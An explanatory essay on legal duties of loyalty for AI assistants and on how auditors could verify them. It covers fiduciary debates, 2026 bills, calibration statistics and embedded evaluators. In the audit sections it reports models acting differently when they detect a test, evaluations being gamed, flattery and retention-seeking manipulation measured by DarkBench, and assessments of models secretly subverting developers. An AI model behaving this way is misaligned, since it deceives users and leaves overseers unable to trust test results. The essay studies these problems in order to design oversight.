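The law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen are the best-known critics of information fiduciaries. *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* is about platforms such as Facebook, but their main legal objection would apply to many AI companies. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Pozen points out that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware must put stockholders' welfare first wherever the law leaves them a choice. Directors would therefore have to put stockholders ahead of users unless a duty to users removed that choice.

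Tuch (2020) replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that Delaware law never lets directors break other laws to make a profit. Directors who knowingly let a company violate its duties to users could themselves be liable. Financial firms already owe duties to their clients, and Tuch finds no sign that courts or the firms regard these duties as incompatible with serving shareholders.

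Tuch's argument is more convincing for legally binding duties, but Pozen's point still holds where a duty is vague or voluntary. If the only legal requirement is to "act in the user's best interests", directors can choose the most profitable reading of it. A specific ban on rewarding return visits leaves them much less room for interpretation. Pozen's point applies most strongly to Lange's internal measures, because no legal remedy backs them up.

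Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would make companies look trustworthy and weaken support for tougher rules. Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair". One problem was a bargain that Balkin had suggested with Jonathan Zittrain, in which companies that accepted the duties would be exempt from many state privacy laws. A loyalty law for AI doesn't need such a bargain, and Lange and the Stanford brief both call for other regulation alongside a loyalty law.

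Pozen would rather target harmful business models directly, for instance by banning certain ways of earning revenue. That could work for sponsored advice, but it probably wouldn't work for subscriptions, because a ban can't stop a company from wanting its customers to renew.

Free speech protections are another obstacle in the United States. Balkin hoped that fiduciary status would give the government more room to regulate. Pozen doubts it, because the Supreme Court has since declined to treat professional speech as a separate category. The confidence clause seems most vulnerable to a free speech challenge because it regulates what an assistant says. Rules about how a company trains its model or takes money from sponsors might be easier to defend.

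### Paternalism and the wish for reassurance

A loyal assistant could end up nagging its users. Erickson responds that it should act as an adviser rather than a moral authority. If someone asks about vaping, for example, it can warn them about the risks and still give them the information.

In a harder case that Lange raises, a company decides that users would be better off with an assistant that resists them more. It announces the change and its reasons, and goes ahead even though it expects to lose engagement. Lange still considers this a breach of good faith, even if the company is right about what is good for users, because users never authorized it to impose that view on them.

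That is compatible with making an overconfident assistant more cautious, because correcting its stated confidence gives Suzy accurate odds without imposing a view of how she should live. She can still claim now if she would rather have the money at 63 than at 83. Lange also regards flattery as a breach of both loyalty and candour, so a company would have a duty to correct it. The referral clause is harder to defend against charges of paternalism, especially if Suzy has already said that she doesn't want to see a planner. The assistant could suggest a planner once, explain why, and then help her as well as it can.

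Some people want comfort. If Suzy has already made her choice and can't undo it, she gains nothing from hearing the break-even age again. An assistant can truthfully tell her that many people make the same choice for good reasons. A company could also let users choose how warm the assistant sounds, as long as the setting doesn't change how certain the assistant claims to be.

Erickson accepts that honesty may reduce satisfaction in the short term but hopes it will build trust over time. The short-term drop looks real, since people in Naveed and Fain's experiments were less satisfied with the more accurate assistant. This is a good reason to prefer a legal duty to a voluntary one, because a company that became more careful on its own might lose users to more flattering rivals. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of that risk.

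### Where advice begins, and what it costs

*Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* notes that loyalty duties are often criticized as vague. For chatbots, the most awkward boundary is between advice and information. "Most people in your position claim at 63" is phrased as information, but Suzy could easily take it as advice.

If a duty began only once the assistant knew her circumstances, a company could avoid it by never asking about them. That would discourage asking about her spouse, a question she needs to hear. One solution is to apply the confidence clause to both information and advice, since false certainty does similar harm in both, and the referral clause only to answers that recommend a course of action to a particular person. Some cases would still be borderline, as they are with human advisers.

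The duties could also end free advice. Erickson responds that the industry has plenty of money and that doctors and lawyers manage with similar obligations. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, argue that if AI companies find their systems too complex to make loyal, that is a reason not to deploy them. Neither reply adequately addresses the people who would lose the service. Free ChatGPT users already appear to cost OpenAI more than they bring in, and the fiduciary duty for brokers reduced the number of firms entering the market.

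How serious this is depends on the type of cost. Testing an assistant costs roughly the same however many people use it. If it cost $10 million a year, a company with 500 million users would pay two cents per user, while one with 50,000 users would pay $200 per user. Rules requiring testing would therefore threaten small companies much more than the free plans of large ones.

Compensation is different because it grows with the number of users. A company that had to pay for every bad pension answer might stop answering pension questions. Regulators could avoid this by penalizing only systematic faults, such as a pattern of overconfidence about pensions, but then Suzy might get nothing for her loss.

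### Bills and laws in 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a loyalty duty in the United States is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he released as a draft in June 2026. It would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents and require them to act like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). Agents could not benefit their own side in ways that harm the user. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (蕃新聞, 2026) adds that the FTC would set standards and accredit independent bodies to vet providers. Online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers would have to let users choose at least one approved provider.

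According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the Act was still a discussion draft in August and its future in the Senate was uncertain. Like their own proposal, the Act concerns agents that act for people, so it might not cover a chatbot that only tells Suzy when to claim.

A New Jersey bill, A5607, would apply product liability to chatbots. Providers would have a duty to ensure that their products don't injure users, and could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill would also restrict the use of chat logs for advertising and training. Lawmakers introduced it on October 5, and it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November. It is almost the reverse of Lange's duty because it depends on injury, not on whose interests the company served. It could help someone harmed by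 a chatbot's honest mistake, but not someone who received conflicted advice and wasn't harmed.

States have done more about companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found such laws in force in New York, California and Hawaii by September, with nine more states following in 2027. Most require extra protection for minors, generally including reasonable measures against maximizing their engagement. Several forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to other professions, including dietitians and attorneys.

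The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, includes provisions on optimizing for engagement. The tracker has categories for engagement and advertising but none for loyalty, which suggests that lawmakers have mostly targeted particular practices.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law, S9051B, on October 28. It restricts twelve kinds of companion features for users under 18, including flattery and simulated emotions. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) says the law can also cover general-purpose assistants, and that companies must treat every user as a child until they establish otherwise. If Suzy lived in New York, she might get a less flattering assistant until she proved she was an adult.

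## Could anyone check that an AI assistant keeps its duties?

A legal duty does little for Suzy if nobody can tell when a company breaches it. She can't judge the advice herself, so an auditor would have to. The auditor could test the assistant's answers with only an account and some money, but would need consent, or a law that compels access, to inspect the company's internal records.

Outside tests are better than records at detecting careless advice. Disloyalty is easier to detect from records because it depends partly on why a company made its choices. The four invented clauses in the previous section show the difference.

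| Clause | What outside tests can show | What records can add |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Whether answers are right as often as they sound | Whether staff knew about a gap and left it |
| Reward | Almost nothing | What training rewarded and why one version beat another |
| Sponsorship | Whether the assistant favors certain products | Who pays, and what the model's instructions tell it to do |
| Referral | Whether it refers people in scripted cases | Whether staff cut referrals because they lost users |

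### Does it sound as sure as it should?

A calibration audit uses questions with known answers, such as the limit on a tax-free account or the rules for a surviving spouse's pension. Suppose the assistant gives 200 answers at 90% confidence and 140 are right. It is right 70% of the time, so the gap is 20 points. Another 200 questions would give a slightly different result, and the usual 95% margin of error is

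1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064

The true gap is therefore 20 points give or take about 6, well beyond the five points that the confidence clause allows.

Smaller breaches take much more work to prove. If 166 of the 200 answers were right, the gap would be 7 points with a margin of about 5, so the assistant might still be within the limit. The auditor would need about 1,400 answers to cut the margin to 2 points, and each would have to answer a different question. If the auditor asked 20 questions ten times each, and the assistant repeated its answer to each question every time, the sample would effectively be 20 answers and the margin would be about 20 points.

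Most advice doesn't come with a percentage, so the auditor could show the answers to ordinary readers and ask how sure the assistant sounds. If they typically take "claim now" to mean 95% sure, the auditor can score it as 95%. This is better than asking the assistant for a percentage afterwards, because Suzy never sees that number.

Calibration is also too easy to achieve to be the only measure. Suppose two assistants each get 60% of questions right. One says "60% sure" every time. The other says "90% sure" on half of the questions and "30% sure" on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second tells users which answers to rely on. Its Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the first (lower is better), so an audit should report both calibration and the Brier score.

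The auditor should test the app the public uses. OpenAI points out that performance depends on both the model and the setup around it. If the app instructs the model to sound more decisive, a test of the model alone could miss that instruction.

### Mystery shoppers who differ in one detail

An auditor can use software to do what mystery shoppers did when they visited advisers in Boston. The auditor runs pairs of conversations that differ in only one detail, so any consistent difference in the advice must come from that detail.

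An auditor could test whether hearsay sways an assistant's advice by having simulated users ask it when to claim retirement benefits. Half say a friend told them that claiming early is best, and the other half say a friend recommended waiting. Both groups report the same ages, benefits and health. If the assistant recommends claiming now to 70% of the first group and 40% of the second, the friend's opinion is swaying its advice. The auditor can establish this without knowing which recommendation is right. The two groups must not express different preferences, though, because a good adviser should take into account a statement like "I'd rather have the money while I'm healthy."

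The detail could also be whether the shopper pays. Suppose the auditor records how often the assistant asks about a spouse before it recommends anything, and the rate is close to 50%. To detect a difference of 5 points between the free and paid plans, the auditor needs this many conversations on each:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference. The audit would need about 1,600 conversations on each plan, or 3,200 altogether. By comparison, the first Boston study had 284 visits. Detecting a 10-point difference would take only about 400 on each plan.

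Matching the conversations can reduce the number needed. Suppose the auditor runs each script once on each plan, and the assistant behaves differently in only 15% of the pairs. In 10% it asks about the spouse only on the paid plan, and in 5% only on the free one. The difference is still 5 points, but about 470 pairs would now be enough.

A difference between plans would matter to users whatever its cause, but it wouldn't prove that advertising was responsible, because the free plan may run a smaller model. The sponsorship clause is similarly hard to check, because an auditor can see that an assistant keeps recommending one annuity but not whether the insurer paid for it. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that companies aren't required to disclose such conflicts of interest and have no standard way to do so.

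### When nobody knows the right answer

Nobody can say in advance whether Suzy should wait until 70, but an auditor can still find some kinds of overconfidence.

One method is to ask the same question many times in different words. If the assistant says "claim now" in 60 replies out of 100 and "wait" in the other 40, always sounding 95% sure, at most 60 of the replies can be right. It is overconfident by at least 35 points, whichever answer is correct. (An assistant that gives the same wrong answer every time would pass, so this finds only the minimum amount of overconfidence.)

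For pensions, the auditor can also use life tables, which give the chance that someone of a given age will live to 81. If that chance is 60% and the assistant promises that waiting will pay off, the promise is hype even if Suzy lives to 100.

There may be no such table for a divorce settlement or a career change. The auditor could then give the same case to 20 independent professionals. If 12 recommend one course and eight another, an assistant needs a very good reason to sound certain. But professionals can share a mistake, as the Canadian advisers did about expensive funds, so the panel is better evidence of how much reasonable advisers disagree than of who is right.

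Even when people disagree about what a good outcome is, an auditor can check the parts of the advice that have right answers. The assistant should calculate the break-even age correctly, ask about the spouse, and give the same advice to people who differ only in what they hope to hear.

### What the records would have to include

To check the reward clause, an inspector would need to know the signals used in training and the weight of each. For each of several hundred advice questions, the inspector could write a correct answer and a pleasing but wrong one, then score both with the company's system. Suppose the correct answers score 0.3 higher on correctness and the wrong ones score 0.5 higher on approval. By the formula in the previous section, approval can safely have up to 37.5% of the weight. If the company gives it 45%, training will favor the wrong answers.

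The inspector should also check what each signal measures, whatever the company calls it. OpenAI has argued that return visits show ChatGPT is useful, so a signal named "long-term usefulness" could measure retention.

Release decisions are where outside tests fail most completely. Suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 80% | 80% |
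| Average stated confidence | 81% | 84% |
| Subscribers who renew | 95.0% | 95.4% |

The company releases B because more people renewed. B is overconfident by four points, which is within the limit, so an outside audit finds no breach. The company never releases version A, so outsiders have nothing to compare B with. The conflict of interest affected which version the company chose, but no single answer shows this, because B would have given the same answers if the company had released it for writing better code.

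The flattery in the GPT-4o update was easy to see, but even then the public learned what role the test results had played only because OpenAI and some of its employees described it.

An inspector would therefore want the test results for both released and rejected versions, and the written reasons for each decision. Written reasons can be self-serving, so it would help to look at many decisions together. Sometimes the company will have had to choose between a version that kept more users and one that was better calibrated. If it chose the version that kept more users nine times out of ten, that pattern would be stronger evidence of its priorities than anything staff wrote at the time.

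The inspection should also cover staff targets. If a team's bonuses depend on daily active users, its members have a reason to prefer Version B even if nobody mentions renewals in the meeting.

### Tests of loyalty and manipulation

Several groups have begun to build tests for loyal AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, jointly run *Loyal Agents*, a project on AI agents that buy things and make decisions for people. The main risk it identifies is that developers will optimize these agents for vendors, platforms or hidden incentives. Consumer Reports plans to test benchmarks that measure an AI system's loyalty.

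The most developed result so far is *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a framework that the Stanford project commissioned. It tests whether an agent honors its contractual duties of loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, and whether it gets the confirmations that the law requires. Anyone can rerun the tests, but there must be a promise to test against. *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (Loyal Agents, 2026) reports that none of the consumer terms it surveyed expressly accepts a duty of loyalty. Most instead allocate risk between the company and the user.

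This work addresses mainly commercial incentives that resemble commissions. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* gives the example of a travel agent that resists hidden kickbacks. A test for kickbacks could catch an agent that books a sponsor's hotel, but it would probably miss a company that chose a more confident assistant because subscribers who used it renewed more often.

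The benchmark *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the subscription problem. It tested 14 models for *dark patterns*, designs that manipulate people into acting against their own intentions. The researchers chose its six categories mainly by considering what a chatbot company that sells subscriptions would have an incentive to do. They then wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke such behavior and had three of the 14 models judge all the replies.

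The judges found one category, "user retention", in 77% of the relevant conversations, with rates ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The category covers attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user and doesn't measure whether anyone came back. It is also separate from sycophancy, which Claude 3 Opus showed only 1% of the time, compared with 84% for user retention.

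These figures don't show how often the models manipulate people in ordinary use, because the prompts were designed to elicit manipulation. The models are also old now. And Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test the private system prompts in companies' own apps, where a company might instruct a model to keep people talking. DarkBench tests for behavior that a retention incentive might produce, but it can't show that the incentive caused it.

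### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outsiders can now see part of what goes on inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what the six METR employees publish, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

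In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the details of their assignments, which are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Company | Assessor | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from building its models |
| Anthropic | Accenture, a consulting firm | Model behavior, alignment and safeguards |
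| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor for it |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models, especially during training |

None of these assignments examines whether revenue or retention affects the advice people get. Apollo's comes close in one respect. It will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, using training data and records of changes to training. Similar material could show whether training rewarded answers that bring people back. But Apollo is looking for models that disobey their developer, and an assistant that flatters subscribers may be doing what its developer's reward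 signals reinforce.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the assignment closest to users' interests, since it will review OpenAI's tests for manipulation. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they ask for. They can publicly report what access OpenAI refused, but they can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under these terms, an inspector who compared Versions A and B above might be unable to publish the comparison, because the company never released A.

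OpenAI's assessors also have no access to the company's internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That would be a serious gap in a commercial audit, because some of what the public knows about the GPT-4o update came from employees who described Slack discussions. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

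METR's wider access at Anthropic might let it see release decisions and staff targets if someone asked it to look. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators with this kind of access can follow a company's decisions about how it builds and deploys its models, and talk to employees.

Publishing the findings would be harder. When METR examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Renewal rates and A/B test results would be at least as useful to a competitor. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that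 both Anthropic and OpenAI have wanted significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets.

One solution is to publish the verdict and send the evidence to someone who can act on it. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For a duty owed to users, a regulator would be a better recipient, because that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

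### Assistants that keep changing

Companies update their assistants so often that an audit can be out of date within weeks. Outside tests can keep up because software can rerun them weekly. But a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag a compliant company two or three times a year. If the auditor counted a failure only when a second test on fresh questions confirmed it, false alarms would fall to about one every eight years.

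An inspector could also assess the company instead of one model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this for the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An inspector checking for commercial incentives could similarly examine how a company chooses its reward signals and decides what to release, since those practices probably last longer than any one version of a model.

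Personalization is harder to check. An assistant with a memory may give Suzy different advice from what it gives a new account with the same question. It may also flatter only the people who respond to flattery, as one model did in a 2024 experiment where 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain about 20 such people. Even if the assistant misled all of them, the overall rate would rise by only two points, which could easily be mistaken for chance. An auditor would have to build accounts with long histories, including histories of lonely or easily led people, and report their results separately. Users could also donate real conversations.

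### Models and companies that prepare for the test

A model may recognize that it is being audited and behave better than usual. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing a finished model isn't enough. Mystery shopping helps because a rambling message about a pension looks less like a test than a multiple-choice question does. The auditor can also measure the problem by giving the assistant the same cases in both forms. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is 4 points on the multiple-choice questions and 15 on the rambling messages, the second figure is the better guide to what users get. The company also shouldn't know which accounts belong to the auditor.

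Companies can also train a model on the questions it will face. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. An auditor can keep most of the questions secret, replace them regularly, and compare results on the secret and published ones. A much better score on the published questions would suggest that the company had trained for them. Some training to the test would be welcome, though, because a company that made its assistant well calibrated on thousands of unseen questions would have met the confidence clause.

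Secret questions don't protect the reward clause, because a company that knows inspectors will read its release decisions can write them with inspectors in mind. Interviews with employees and access to raw test results would make this easier to detect, which is a good reason to want more than documents chosen by the company.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends for income on the company it audits has the same kind of conflict of interest that the audit is supposed to find. Standard & Poor's gave higher bond ratings after it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and an AI auditor could become more lenient for the same reason. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at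 least $1 billion in this field over five years.

Refusing payment removes only part of the conflict of interest. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. An assessor may also hope for future business. According to press reports cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. AI judges may also need checking for bias. In DarkBench, the Gemini model that helped grade the replies judged Gemini models' bias toward their own brand more leniently than the other judges did.

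A stronger arrangement would charge every large AI company a fee, put the money in a common fund, and have a regulator assign the auditors. Companies then couldn't choose lenient auditors or dismiss strict ones. Anthropic has compared METR to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't decide which records are too sensitive for them to use. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies, including how to fund them and keep them independent.
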